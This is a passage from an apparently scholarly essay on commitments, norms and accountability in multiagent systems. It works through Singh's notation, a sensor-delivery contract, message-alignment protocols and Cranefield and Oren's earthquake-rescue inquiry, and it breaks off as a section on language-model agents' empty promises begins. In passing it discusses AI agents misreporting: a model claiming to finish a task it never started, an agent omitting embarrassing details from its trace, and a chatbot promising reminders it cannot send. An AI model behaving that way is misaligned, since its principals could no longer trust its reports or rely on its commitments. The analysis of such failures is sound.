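Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, doesn't try to analyse the relation at all. Like Wallace, he takes it as given, and he concentrates on recording what happens to it. He writes a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

and it means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, adds a fifth place for the organisation within which the commitment arises and which can hear complaints about it. He wrote that paper for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, in which research institutes share buoys, gliders and other instruments. A researcher who borrows an instrument there might commit to return it within an hour of a request.

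At any time, a commitment is in one of these states:

- conditional: the debtor has made the commitment, but neither the antecedent nor the consequent is true yet;
- detached: the antecedent has come true, so the debtor now owes the consequent unconditionally;
- satisfied: the consequent has come true;
- violated: the antecedent came true, but the consequent no longer can;
- expired: the antecedent can no longer come true, so the debtor owes nothing;
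- terminated: one of the parties has ended the commitment.

A commitment can be satisfied without being detached. If a seller commits to send goods once the buyer pays, but sends them before payment, it has done everything it committed to do. The buyer does not owe the price under this commitment, so a careful seller would want a second commitment in which the buyer is the debtor.

A commitment is violated only when its consequent has become impossible, which in practice requires a deadline. A supplier that commits to deliver sensors, with no date, can fail to deliver them for years and truthfully claim that it still might. With a deadline, the state of the commitment can be determined from dated messages. In an example from Singh's slides, a seller quotes prices for figs and pears on 1 June and commits to ship each order within four days of payment. The buyer accepts and pays for both on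 2 June. The seller ships the figs on 3 June but never ships the pears. A database query then returns the fig order as discharged on 3 June and the pear order as violated on 7 June. The query for violations is 413 lines long, but such queries can be generated automatically from the commitment.

### Who may change a commitment

Detachment, satisfaction, violation and expiry follow from events. The parties can also change a commitment deliberately, but Singh limits which changes each may make. Only the debtor can create a commitment, either directly or through an earlier commitment of its own. If a buyer's program announces that the supplier has committed to deliver, the supplier owes nothing. The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing about the consequent, and can cancel it at the risk of a sanction. The creditor can release the debtor, as Stephanie does when she tells Tom not to bother.

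The debtor can also delegate the commitment to another debtor, and the creditor can assign it to another creditor. Tan and Thoen show why it matters to be precise about delegation. A seller who has to deliver goods to a buyer hires a transport company. The transport company owes delivery to the seller, not to the buyer, and the seller still owes delivery to the buyer. If the goods don't arrive, the buyer claims against the seller, who can make a separate claim against the transport company.

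To express this, Tan and Thoen borrow two action operators from Filipe Santos and José Carmo, one for doing something oneself and another for ensuring that it happens, possibly through others. The seller has to ensure delivery. The transport company might have to carry the goods itself, if the seller chose it for a special skill (their example is moving Horowitz's grand piano). In either case the seller has transferred only the agency of the delivery, and only a transfer of liability would release it from responsibility. *A logical model of transfer of obligations in trade contracts* (Tan and Thoen, 1998) analyses this difference further. An agent that passes its tasks to other agents normally transfers only agency. Singh allows for both possibilities, and the original debtor's commitment can be suspended during the delegation and resumed if the delegate fails.

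The standard example of assignment is the bill of lading, the document a buyer uses to claim goods from a ship. Traders often sell a cargo of oil several times while it is at sea, and each time the right to claim the oil passes to the new holder of the bill. The transport company's duty to deliver the oil stays the same, but it now owes that duty to the new holder.

In Singh's account, the creditor can release the debtor from a commitment or assign it to another creditor. This makes his commitments close to Hart's control theory, and they work best where that theory does. They don't fit even all promises. Stephanie can release Tom from his promise, but she can't assign it to a neighbour who is moving on the same day, at least not without asking him.

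A record also has to include the reason a commitment ended. In Singh's ocean paper, "terminated" is the general final state, and a rule sorts terminated commitments by what was true when they ended. If the antecedent was true and the consequent false, the commitment counts as violated. This gives the right result when a supplier takes the money and then cancels. Taken literally, the rule would also count a violation when a customer pays and then releases the supplier from the commitment, so a release has to override the rule.

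### Other kinds of norm

People also hold one another to standards that nobody has promised to meet. Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, begin with expectations, such as the convention that the last person out of a meeting room switches off the lights. An expectation becomes a norm when an organisation recognises it as legitimate, and whoever leaves last is then accountable for switching off the lights. They distinguish types of norm, each with an antecedent and a consequent.

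| Norm | Account-giver | What the account-giver answers for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | The party that makes the promise | Bringing about the consequent if the antecedent holds | A seller promises goods in return for payment |
| Dialectical commitment | The party that makes the claim | The truth of the consequent if the antecedent holds | A seller states that it owns the goods |
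| Authorisation | The party that grants it | The other party's being able to do what it has permission to do | A factory owner lets a client visit a restricted site |
| Prohibition | The party that must refrain | Not bringing about the consequent while the antecedent holds | An employee must not reveal trade secrets |
| Power | The party that grants it | The other party's act having its intended effect | A manufacturer lets a buyer cancel an order by giving notice |

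Dialectical commitments are easy to overlook because they concern what is already true and don't require anyone to act. They make a false report a breach in itself. If a supplier's agent writes that the sensors have left the warehouse when they are still on the shelf, the supplier has broken a dialectical commitment, even if the sensors reach the buyer on time. The same would apply to a language model that reports finishing a task it never started.

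A power lets its holder change the parties' norms, whereas an authorisation concerns an ordinary action like entering a building. Someone can have the power to do something without being allowed to do it. In the ocean project, a system administrator can admit new members by creating accounts, but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she does it anyway, the account works and the new member is admitted, but she has violated a prohibition, so the organisation may later revoke the account and penalise her.

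On Chopra and Singh's account, the party who grants an authorisation is accountable for it to the party who receives it. Suppose the client travels to the factory on the agreed day and finds the gate locked. The client has standing to complain and the owner has to explain, because the client relied on being able to go in and the owner controls the gate. They add that an authorisation works as a prohibition on the granter, who must not obstruct what he has allowed.

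This notion of permission is stronger than Hohfeld's privilege. If your neighbour says you may pick apples from his tree, he can no longer complain when you pick them, but he hasn't promised to leave his garden gate open. Permissions in a contract are usually part of what someone is paying for, so it makes sense to read them in the stronger sense. Casual permissions are different, and we should not treat all of them as creating obligations.

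Singh's ocean paper also differs from Chopra and Singh's account on what breaches an authorisation. Suppose the owner of an instrument authorises a colleague to use it between seven and nine in the evening. In the ocean paper, the colleague violates the authorisation if he uses the instrument at ten, but if he comes at eight and finds it locked away, there is no violation under the rule for terminated norms. On Chopra and Singh's account, the owner violates the authorisation if the instrument is locked away at eight, and would need a separate prohibition to cover use at ten. Two programs that both recorded an "authorisation" could therefore give different answers about who had broken it.

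An agent must be able to break any of these norms. Singh imagines an insurer that wants to approve any replacement part costing more than 500 dollars before a mechanic orders it. The insurer could have the software block unapproved orders, or it could have the mechanic commit to getting approval first. The block would prevent breaches, but a mechanic who urgently needed a part could not order it without approval. If he had only made a commitment, he could order the part and explain himself afterwards. As with Lindberg's puppets, an agent that cannot do otherwise has nothing to account for.

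### The sensor contract

A supplier's agent offers a buyer 200 sensors. Under the offer, the supplier commits to deliver them by Friday noon if the buyer pays 6,000 euros by Tuesday noon, and to refund 2 per cent of the price for each day of delay. The agent sends the offer, but the supplier is the debtor. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh think it makes little sense to call software accountable, and they allow only people and organisations as parties.

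In Singh's notation, the delivery commitment is

D = C(supplier, buyer, buyer pays €6,000 by Tuesday noon, supplier delivers 200 sensors by Friday noon)

The refund depends on what has become of D. Singh's notation allows this, because the state of one commitment can be the antecedent of another. Two per cent of 6,000 euros is 120 euros, so for each full day k after the deadline (k = 1, 2, 3 and so on) there is a commitment

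Rₖ = C(supplier, buyer, D is violated and the sensors are still missing k days after Friday noon, supplier refunds €120)

The buyer pays on Monday and the sensors arrive on Sunday at noon, exactly two days late.

| Time | Event | Delivery commitment D | Refund commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous week | The supplier's agent sends the offer | Conditional | Conditional |
| Monday | The buyer pays €6,000 | Detached | Conditional |
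| Friday noon | The deadline passes without a delivery | Violated | Conditional |
| Saturday noon | The first day of delay is complete | Violated | R₁ detached: supplier owes €120 |
| Sunday noon | The second day is complete and the sensors arrive | Violated | R₂ detached: supplier owes €240 in total; R₃ and later ones expired |

The breach occurs at noon on Friday, and the buyer is entitled to complain from then on. No event has to trigger the breach, because it is the absence of a delivery, which both programs can infer from the time and their records.

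If the buyer had not paid until Wednesday, D would have expired on Tuesday at noon, and the supplier could have kept its sensors without breaking any commitment, though it would still have had to deal with the payment. If the supplier had cancelled on Wednesday after taking the payment, the record would show a violation. If the buyer had released the supplier from D that day, D would have ended without a violation.

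The terms also set no date for the refund, so R₁ and R₂ can stay detached indefinitely without the supplier violating them. Singh's fruit seller has a similar commitment to return the whole price if it fails to ship, but it must do so within nine days of the violation. The sensor contract needs a deadline like this so that failing to refund the buyer counts as a second breach.

### Is a late delivery still a delivery?

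Another problem with D is that it commits the supplier to deliver by Friday noon, which is impossible once that time has passed. Going by the notation alone, the supplier's only reason to send the sensors over the weekend is that each further day costs it 120 euros. After fifty days it would have refunded the entire price, and the refunds would continue. The buyer surely expected the sensors to remain due after the deadline.

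Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira distinguish a missed deadline from a violated obligation. They model their rules on the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, under which a seller may sometimes remedy a failure after the delivery date and a buyer may grant extra time. In their system, a debtor who misses the deadline commits a "deadline violation" but can still fulfil the obligation until the creditor chooses to denounce the failure, at which point the obligation is permanently violated.

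Under these rules, the supplier has missed its deadline by Friday afternoon but must still deliver. Sunday's delivery fulfills the obligation unless the buyer denounces the failure on Saturday, perhaps because it has found sensors elsewhere.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira also add a "liveline", the time from which fulfilment counts, and the creditor may object to anything earlier. They add it because the convention lets a buyer refuse goods that arrive before the agreed date, for instance to avoid paying for storage.

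Their treatment is closer to what traders want, but it relies heavily on the creditor. A small buyer that depends on one large supplier may never dare to denounce anything, and the record would then show every obligation as fulfilled. The deadline violation would still be on record, though, and the contract can attach the refund to that. In Singh's notation, a further commitment to deliver by some later date if D is violated gives a similar result. Both approaches require someone to define lateness in advance.

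### What a record of norms leaves out

Many contracts contain terms that no program can evaluate. Singh's slides include a real contract from 2003, in which a university juggling club agreed to perform at a dinner in Canterbury for £160. Some of its clauses would be easy to formalise, such as the one under which the club keeps £90 and returns the rest if the organisers cancel with at least 24 hours' notice. But the contract also restricts outdoor performances in "strong winds", and it makes the club liable for injuries to guests unless the organisers failed to provide "a suitable area". The parties could define "strong winds" by a reading from an agreed instrument, which would be precise but might stop a safe performance. They could also give someone the power to decide. The term would still be vague, but the record would show who made the decision.

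The sensor contract has a milder form of the same problem. It is unclear whether 200 sensors count as a delivery of 200 sensors if twelve of them don't work. If they had arrived at five o'clock on Sunday, the parties could have argued over whether they were two or three days late.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose the supplier has only 200 sensors left and has promised all of them to each of two buyers. In Herrestad and Krogh's logic, the supplier's side of each obligation obeys the usual axioms. These imply that a party obliged to do each of two things is obliged to do both together, and that it can't be obliged to do something and also obliged not to do it. Since the supplier can't deliver the same sensors to both buyers, the two promises produce a contradiction. This is a poor result, because people often make incompatible promises and owe something to both promisees. Singh's notation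 can represent both commitments without contradiction, and a supplier that serves one buyer violates its commitment to the other. But the notation doesn't determine which buyer should get the sensors.

Breaching an obligation is sometimes the better choice. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher in the ocean project discovers a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of a bay and reports it to the press on his own initiative, although he had agreed not to publish the data. The record correctly shows a violation, but the project excuses him because he was protecting public health. Chopra and Singh therefore distinguish violation from punishment. A nurse who saves a patient's life with a prohibited drug has violated a norm but may deserve a reward for doing so.

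Some breaches leave no evidence that the creditor can see. Chopra and Singh call accountability meaningless if the account-taker cannot observe what the account-giver is accountable for, and they want both parties to be able to observe every condition in a norm. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira assume that everyone knows when an obligation has been fulfilled, which is false in international trade. A buyer in Hong Kong cannot see whether the seller has loaded the goods in Rotterdam, so the buyer pays on presentation of a bill of lading signed by the transport company. The document then triggers the payment, not the loading, so a forged bill will trigger it too.

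"Meaningless" is too strong for prohibitions. An employee who leaks a trade secret breaks his obligation whether or not his employer can observe the leak, and he can be called to account years later if it comes out. It is more accurate to say that the creditor cannot enforce a norm with unobservable conditions until evidence turns up. Even observable events may reach the two parties' programs at different times, so that only one of them has recorded a breach.

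Finally, a recorded norm need not be a moral obligation. Two companies could use Singh's notation to commit to fixing prices, and a program would report a violation when one of them started to compete honestly. Conversely, an arsonist would wrong Stephanie by burning down her house even if no organisation had written down a norm against it.

Even where a record and a moral obligation match, the record may be closed too early. Once the supplier has paid the 240 euros, both of its commitments are settled as far as they can be. But if it knew on Monday that it could not deliver by Friday and took the money anyway, the buyer may reasonably think the supplier also owes it an explanation.

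## What happens between a breach and a remedy?

The supplier in the sensor contract owes the buyer a refund of 240 euros for delivering two days late, and perhaps an explanation. The buyer first has to notice the breach, notify the supplier and demand an account, then question the account, judge it and settle on a remedy. Schillemans's three phases start with the account, but a dispute can go wrong before that if the two companies' programs disagree about whether there was a breach.

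### When the two records disagree

Companies that trade over the internet usually don't share a database, so each company's program has to work out the state of a commitment from only the messages it has sent or received. Two programs can therefore apply the same contract correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

Suppose the sensor contract lets the buyer pay an escrow service, which holds the money until the sensors arrive. The buyer pays on Monday. The escrow service sends the buyer a receipt but nothing to the supplier.

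| Time | Delivery commitment in the buyer's record | Delivery commitment in the supplier's record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Detached: the buyer has paid | Conditional: no sign of payment |
| Tuesday noon | Detached | Expired: the payment deadline has passed |
| Friday noon | Violated | Expired |

On Friday afternoon, the buyer complains about sensors that the supplier, going by its own record, never had to send.

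*Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) discusses a similar case with a merchant, a customer, a shipper and an escrow service. It calls a commitment aligned when two conditions hold. First, if the creditor's messages imply that the commitment exists, has become unconditional or has been broken, the debtor's messages must imply the same. Second, if the debtor's messages imply that the commitment has been fulfilled or has expired, the creditor's messages must imply the same. The escrow example fails both conditions.

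A method called Tosca solves this by having the parties forward messages to one another. It takes a set of commitments and the messages the parties already exchange, and automatically works out which messages the parties need to forward. In the escrow case, the customer forwards the payment message to the merchant. If the buyer of the sensors did this on Monday, both programs would record a violation on Friday.

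News of the delivery can fail to reach one of the parties in the same way. In King and colleagues' simplest example, the shipper confirms the shipment only to the customer. If it arrives late, the customer can tell that the merchant broke its commitment, but the merchant cannot, and their records never agree again. Similarly, if the carrier reports Sunday's delivery only to the buyer, the supplier's program cannot calculate the refund it owes, so the carrier has to send the supplier a copy of the report.

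Tosca makes alignment possible but does not enforce it. King and colleagues prove that the parties can still reach agreement by sending more messages, whatever they have sent so far. But the buyer might forget to forward the receipt or decide not to. The proof assumes that slow messages and inaccurate clocks do not change anyone's conclusions, so time limits should be about ten times longer than the largest delay. The sensor contract easily meets this condition, but a contract between programs that trade within milliseconds might not.

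A more serious limitation is that the definition is one-sided. It protects debtors from complaints they could not have expected, but it does less for creditors who don't know they have grounds for complaint. Suppose the supplier had also committed to replace the sensors if its own laboratory later found a fault in the batch. If the laboratory finds one and the supplier doesn't tell the buyer, the supplier's record shows that it owes new sensors and the buyer's record does not, yet the commitment still counts as aligned. This kind of disagreement is worse for accountability, because the only party with standing to demand an account doesn't know it has a reason to.

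### Who decides the facts?

Forwarding messages does not help if they contradict one another. Information protocols are designed to prevent such contradictions. They specify what each message must contain and what its sender must already know, instead of fixing the order in which messages arrive.

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) explains such a protocol with the example of a purchase. The buyer's request for a quote contains an order number and an item. The seller's quote must repeat both and add a price, so the seller cannot send it before receiving the request. If the buyer asks about a ball and the seller quotes a price for a hat under the same order number, the quote is invalid. After a valid quote, the buyer can either buy or reject. Both messages fill in the field "done", which can have only one value per order, so the buyer cannot send both.

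Kiko, a programming system, places a checking component between an agent's decision-making code and the network. If a programmer mistakenly writes code that both accepts and rejects a quote, the component sends neither message. Because the component checks information rather than order of arrival, the agents can use a network service that loses or reorders messages.

An agent that passes all these checks can still break its commitments. The supplier's agent could not quote two prices for one order, but it could take the payment and never ship anything.

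*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024) adds rules about who has the authority, or "sayso", to settle each fact. In its example, the buyer and the seller may both name the item and the price, but the buyer has priority over the item and the seller over the price. If both name an item at the same moment, the buyer's choice stands and the seller's attempt has no effect. A second kind of rule makes two actions, such as accepting and rejecting an offer, mutually exclusive. Under a third kind, one action blocks another but not the reverse. For example, once the buyer has rejected an offer, the seller may no longer instruct the shipper.

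If the designers leave out one of these rules, the parties can end up with incompatible records even though everyone has followed the protocol. Suppose the protocol allows a buyer to both accept and reject. The buyer accepts a quote, the seller instructs the shipper, and the buyer then rejects the order just as the shipper delivers it. The order now counts as both rejected and delivered, and the parties will disagree about who owes what. Singh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such faults before anyone uses the protocol. It checked 13 small protocols in less than a second each and found faults only in the three whose names already indicated a fault, such as "Unsafe Purchase".

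Two companies on the internet cannot act on a shared record at the same moment, so a second program translates a Langshaw protocol into ordinary messages. For example, in the translated version, the seller cannot name the item until the buyer sends a message passing on the right to do so.

Langshaw does not deal with deadlines or determine whether anyone has broken a commitment. But its idea of sayso would be useful for the sensor contract, where the refund depends on when the sensors arrived. If the buyer has the final say on the arrival time, it gains by reporting a later one. The supplier has the opposite incentive. The carrier is probably the best choice because the refund does not affect it directly, although it may want to hide a delay of its own.

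### Where to take a complaint

Once both records show a breach, the buyer's agent can notify the supplier and demand an explanation. In Chopra and Singh's account, if the supplier ignores the demand, the buyer can turn to the organisation that recognised the parties' norms. This could be an online marketplace whose rules both companies accepted when they joined.

An organisation of software agents usually cannot coerce anyone. According to Chopra and Singh, its typical sanctions are to cancel a membership or to pass the complaint on to an organisation with a wider scope. The marketplace might exclude the supplier, for instance, but it could not take 240 euros from the supplier's bank account. The organisation can also have obligations to its members. If the marketplace has committed to hear complaints within a week and does not reply to the buyer, the buyer can call the marketplace to account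 too.

The terms on which an agent joins also affect what others can later hold against it. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, require agents to commit explicitly to their responsibilities. In related work, which Cranefield and Oren summarise, Baldoni's group proposes five principles that an organisation must follow if it is to determine who is accountable for what:

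- agents interact only within an organisation;
- an agent joins the organisation by taking on a role;
- the agent must know which powers come with a role before it takes the role on;
- it can be accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted;
- it may state which resources it needs for a goal, and the organisation may provide them or not.

The last principle is harsh on an uninformed agent that asks for too few resources for an impossible goal. If the organisation accepts its terms, the agent is accountable for the failure, because it declared the goal possible when it stated its needs. In the sensor contract, the supplier asked only for payment by Tuesday, so it could not object later that nobody could have obtained 200 sensors by Friday. This seems right when the agent knows more about the task than anyone else, as suppliers usually do about their own stock. It is much less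 fair if the organisation knew that the goal was impossible and let the agent accept it anyway, and then the organisation should have to explain itself as well.

### Patient transfers in a hospital

Chopra and Singh apply their approach to a study by Abraham and Reddy of an academic hospital with 501 beds and 50,000 emergency visits a year. The study followed patients who moved from the emergency department to neurosciences. A physician enters a transfer order, and a third department, Inpatient Access, assigns a bed and notifies the nurses in charge of the other two departments. The emergency department then passes on the patient's information and arranges the move. Abraham and Reddy found many ways this went wrong, and Chopra and Singh compile a list of ten problems from their findings. Three of them show how the approach works.

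Nurses often failed to report free beds because a new patient could mean an hour of cumbersome work, which they wanted to avoid shortly before a shift change. Chopra and Singh propose that Neurosciences commit to the hospital to update the information as soon as a bed becomes available.

The receiving departments also complained that patients arrived from Emergency in poor condition and with incomplete laboratory work. Emergency's charge nurse did not think it was Emergency's job to keep patients well. Under the proposal, Emergency would owe the patient completed laboratory work. Because overwork is a legitimate excuse, the hospital would also give employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity.

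The third problem was that the medical records software did not tell the charge nurse when a physician had ordered a transfer, so nurses had to keep checking. The software's operator would commit to the hospital to notify the departments. The operator would then be accountable for what the software fails to do, and nobody would have to decide whether the software itself could be accountable.

The choice of creditor matters in all three cases. Emergency would owe the laboratory work to the patient, who may be too ill to ask about it. The nurses in Neurosciences notice the omission at once, but they are not the creditor. Neurosciences would owe the information about beds to the hospital, although the waiting patients are in Emergency. The departments that suffer from a breach would have to persuade someone else to complain. Adding these departments as creditors would be a simple improvement.

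Chopra and Singh did not test the redesign in the hospital or claim that it would prevent the ten problems. They think it would make people more aware of what others expect of them and give the hospital grounds for holding a department accountable. That is plausible for the laboratory work, where nobody was sure whose job it was, but less so for the hidden beds, since nurses probably knew they were supposed to report them. Chopra and Singh mention that the hospital could add a rule demoting charge nurses who do not mark clean beds as available, but someone would still have to find out about the beds.

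### Is an inquiry worth the trouble?

Not every disappointing result calls for an explanation. Cranefield and Oren imagine a taxi driver who estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger cannot reasonably complain that 20 was possible. They conclude that the standard should be adequate performance rather than the best possible. This standard is harder to set when a task has several criteria, such as speed, safety and cost, or when the account-taker is mistaken about what the account-giver could have achieved.

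If a trip due to take 30 minutes takes 31, the driver is late, but one minute is hardly worth arguing over unless it made the passenger miss an expensive flight. The account-taker has to weigh the resources an inquiry would use, which may include the time of an ombudsman or a court, against benefits that are hard to predict.

Many of these benefits also go to other people. A buyer that never intends to use the supplier again may take its 240 euros and leave, even though later customers would gain from finding out what went wrong. If each account-taker considers only what it stands to gain or lose, there will be too few inquiries. The marketplace could correct this by requiring an inquiry after, say, a supplier's third late delivery. Cranefield and Oren allow for such norms. They suggest estimating the future benefits of an inquiry with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from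 the results of its earlier choices, but nobody has a good method for estimating them yet.

### Putting an account together

The buyer decides to ask, but the supplier's agent can answer only if it kept a trace of the task. Cranefield and Oren describe this trace as a record of the relevant circumstances at each decision, the options the agent considered, its reasons for its choice and the results it observed. They exclude the agent's general decision-making method, which is the same from task to task.

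An agent has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask. If the supplier's agent did not store the stock figures it relied on and their date, the buyer cannot tell whether the agent made an honest mistake or took the money knowing it might be unable to deliver. Recording everything is expensive and raises privacy concerns, since the supplier's stock record may also show what the supplier has promised other customers. Cranefield and Oren doubt that there is a provably correct choice and suggest that organisations set norms for what a trace must contain. This is sensible, because an agent that chose for itself could omit whatever might later embarrass its principal.

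The agent giving an account often has not done the work. Baldoni's group starts with the example of an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Punishing this agent would achieve nothing. The organisation needs channels for passing the agent's account to someone who can deal with the tree.

Baldoni and colleagues write an accountability agreement as

AA(x, y, r, u)

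and it means that once condition r holds, y may ask x for an account of the process u. For the sensors, x is the supplier, y is the buyer, r is that the deadline has passed and u is the delivery. The agreement commits the supplier to explain the delivery, while the separate commitment D obliges it to deliver. An agreement is useless if x cannot find out what happened, so Baldoni and colleagues also require that x either carry out the process itself or have similar agreements with those who do. The supplier needs one with its carrier.

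Their example is an automated yoghurt factory. A robotic arm places a cup on the conveyor belt while a sensor enables the filler, the filler then fills the cup, and a packager puts on the lid. In their notation, the process is

production = (takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid

where ∧ joins steps that can happen in either order and the dot means "before". A supervising agent accounts to the user for the whole process. It does not fill any cups, but it can ask the filler about that step, and it needs a comparable source for each of the others.

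An account in this system is a sequence of relevant events. It reveals a disturbance if, after those events, the process can no longer finish as planned. Suppose supplies run out at the lid stage. The account of this event, u!, reaches the supervisor, which has a recovery strategy for it and orders more. Formally, the designers replace the process u with

u ∨ h(u!)

where ∨ means "or" and h(u!) consists of the events in the account followed by the recovery. The process now ends acceptably if everything goes to plan, or if the disturbance occurs and the matching recovery follows it. Baldoni and colleagues prove that when the agreements cover every step, the account will be available to the agent in charge of the recovery.

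The proof covers only disturbances that the designers foresaw and know how to recover from. A recovery can also fail, and designers can add further recoveries for such failures, but they have to stop at some point. Cranefield and Oren object that the system assumes fairly similar agents who share a view of the task and for whom a list of events is enough explanation. The system handles the information phase well but leaves out the debate.

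Baldoni and colleagues implemented their agreements in JaCaMo, an existing platform for programming software agents. The platform enforces standing by rejecting a request for an account if the condition r does not hold or if asking is not part of the requester's assigned tasks. But JaCaMo's obligations specify only the agent that has to act, as in the one-agent logic of "ought", so the obligation to give the account has no creditor. Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge this and point to commitments as an alternative that would keep the obligation's direction.

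### What counts as an adequate reply?

The supplier's agent could send the buyer its entire trace, but Cranefield and Oren think few human account-takers would have the time or ability to analyse it. The account-giver could instead select what matters and present it at a suitable level of detail, and the account-taker could ask further questions to fill the gaps. This is more practical, but it lets the party under investigation decide what to leave out. The account-taker should at least be able to inspect the parts of the trace that an answer relies on.

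Suppose the supplier's agent first replies that the carrier did not collect the sensors until Saturday. This is true but explains little. The buyer asks when the supplier booked the carrier, and the agent replies that it was Friday evening, because the warehouse held only 140 sensors until then. The buyer then asks what the agent knew on Monday. The agent produces the latest stock count it had at the time, which showed 200 sensors but was nine days old. Its rules allowed it to rely on any count from the past two weeks.

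The buyer now has an adequate explanation after asking three questions. Cranefield and Oren want agents to answer "what if" questions as well as "why" questions. The buyer could ask whether the agent would have accepted the payment if its rules had required a count from the same day. If the agent would have refused it, the buyer has found a rule worth changing.

Account-givers may blame everything on bad luck. To consider whether a van breakdown excuses a supplier, Cranefield and Oren compare the supplier to a city that maintains its storm drains for the kind of rain that falls once in 20 years, but not once in 100. The city can defend itself better after an extreme flood if other cities maintain theirs to the same standard. The supplier could likewise point out that it left as much time for delivery as other suppliers do. But this appeal to best practice is weak if the entire industry leaves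 too little time. Cranefield and Oren leave open how software should represent best practice and how it should change after an inquiry.

### An inquiry after an earthquake

In the sensor case, the buyer's questions revealed a bad rule rather than a dishonest agent. Cranefield and Oren's rescue scenario takes this further, with robots and drones from several countries clearing debris, rescuing casualties, mapping the area and delivering supplies after an earthquake. A human operator sets their priorities and norms and can call them to account.

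A supply robot has to deliver to a zone where a rescue robot is working, and the supply robot's route blocks the rescue. It agrees to take another route, which should delay it by an hour. On the way it meets an obstacle that is not on its map. Another robot has to clear it, which takes several more hours, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

The operator asks the supply robot for an account, and the robot presents its planned path. When the operator asks why it did not go directly, it replies that the rescue robot was in the way. The rescue robot confirms to the operator that it was carrying out a high-priority rescue. The operator then asks why the supply robot did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that a norm allows such requests only if the mission has a priority above 5 and the latest map is at least a day old. The mission was important enough, but the map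 was only two hours old.

The robot followed its norm correctly, but the norm was unsuitable for an earthquake, when the ground can change within hours. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour for all robots, which would have permitted the request. The operator also sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and orders the mapping drones to postpone their maintenance checks so that they can fly more often for a week.

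The next day, the temperature drops sharply and a mapping drone falls out of the sky. The operator's supervisor holds an inquiry and finds that the drone's battery check ignored temperature, probably because the drone came from a warm country. The operator sends every drone a better check. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The supervisor finds that the postponed maintenance caused the failures and that the operator never consulted a technician about it. From then on, anyone who wants to reduce maintenance must consult a technician first.

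The operator is the account-taker in the first inquiry and an account-giver in the last. This is a good feature of the scenario because people who impose remedies can make mistakes too. But the supervisor questions the operator rather late. The operator was in charge of mission-level norms and may have been responsible for the unsuitable map rule, yet the first inquiry questions only the robots. An account-taker who may have caused the problem should not be the only one to judge it.

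Remedies also accumulate. Cranefield and Oren admit that perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed a new battery check. They compare this to universities, where academics complain about having to submit more and more documentation for approval. Each new requirement may have been a reasonable response to some failure, but together they slow everyone down. A remedy should therefore apply, where possible, only to the agents that have shown they need it. In the sensor case, the supplier would pay the 240 euros and stop relying on old stock counts, and the marketplace would add no requirements for its other members unless they made the same mistake.

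Cranefield and Oren invented this scenario to illustrate their proposal, so it is not evidence that robots can do what it describes. The robots in it remember their reasons, report them accurately and understand what the operator wants to know. Cranefield and Oren propose simulating the scenario to test each skill separately, for example whether an agent can tell that an account does not explain what happened. They also suggest that large language models could advise on judgments and remedies, because their training text contains many examples of people holding one another to account, but they say researchers would first have to evaluate this.

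### What today's industry protocols record

Two widely used standards for agents address the more basic problem of identity and permission. The Agent2Agent protocol specifies how an agent advertises its capabilities and verifies another agent's identity. The Model Context Protocol does something similar for an agent and the tools or data sources it uses. Both use established web methods, such as OAuth, to determine who may use which capability.

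*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) argues that the two protocols leave out the conditions of use. Suppose a company offers a data-analysis service through one of them. The protocol can establish that a customer's agent may use the service, but not whether the agent may keep the results after the session, combine them with another customer's or share them with a third agent. According to Kadaboina, as of April 2026 neither protocol defined a versioned statement of such terms, a record of consent to them or a way to block an agent until it has processed a new version. If the terms change, the customer's agent may carry on under the old ones. Kadaboina notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law, an electronic agent's contracts bind its human principal even if she is unaware of them.

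He proposes extending both protocols with three kinds of record. The service publishes its terms as a list of clauses, each with a permanent identifier. The calling agent then records whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it, and the service must block any function governed by a disputed clause. Finally, each time the agent attempts an action, it records which clause it consulted, what it decided and why. For example, an agent might refuse to combine data from several sessions because a clause prohibits doing so for behavioural profiling.

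The proposal grew out of Kadaboina's work for a consumer technology company, building a system that recorded which version of the terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Software can check every clause before every action, so Kadaboina thinks it can offer "proof of adherence" rather than just the proof of acceptance that people give.

His evidence that current agents ignore terms is weaker. It comes from a 2025 survey of 30 agents, which found explicit statements for only 6 that their web crawlers respect robots.txt, the file in which a website lists pages that crawlers should avoid. For another 16, the survey found no clear statement about such exclusions, but that doesn't show that their crawlers ignore them.

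"Proof of adherence" is also too strong a name. Kadaboina used a program to check that the design has certain properties, such as that no agent can use a service without a record of consent. Digital signatures can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, and an outside ledger can guard against two parties colluding to rewrite their records. None of this proves that the agent's stated reason was its real one, or that it did what it recorded. Kadaboina lists reliance on an agent's own statements as a limitation.

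The extension would still be useful, because an account-taker could at least ask about a specific clause and decision. But all three records concern what the calling agent may and must do. In the sensor contract, the buyer's agent would be the caller and the supplier's agent would provide the service. The records could show that the buyer followed all the supplier's terms, but not that the supplier delivered two days late.

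## Do language-model agents keep their commitments and report truthfully?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to remind her tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and it replies that it will. An ordinary chatbot runs only when someone writes to it, so it won't send the reminder. Notations like Singh's record what a debtor owes, but not whether the debtor is able to do it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that neither the agent's tools nor the software around it could carry out.

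### Promises that nothing can carry out

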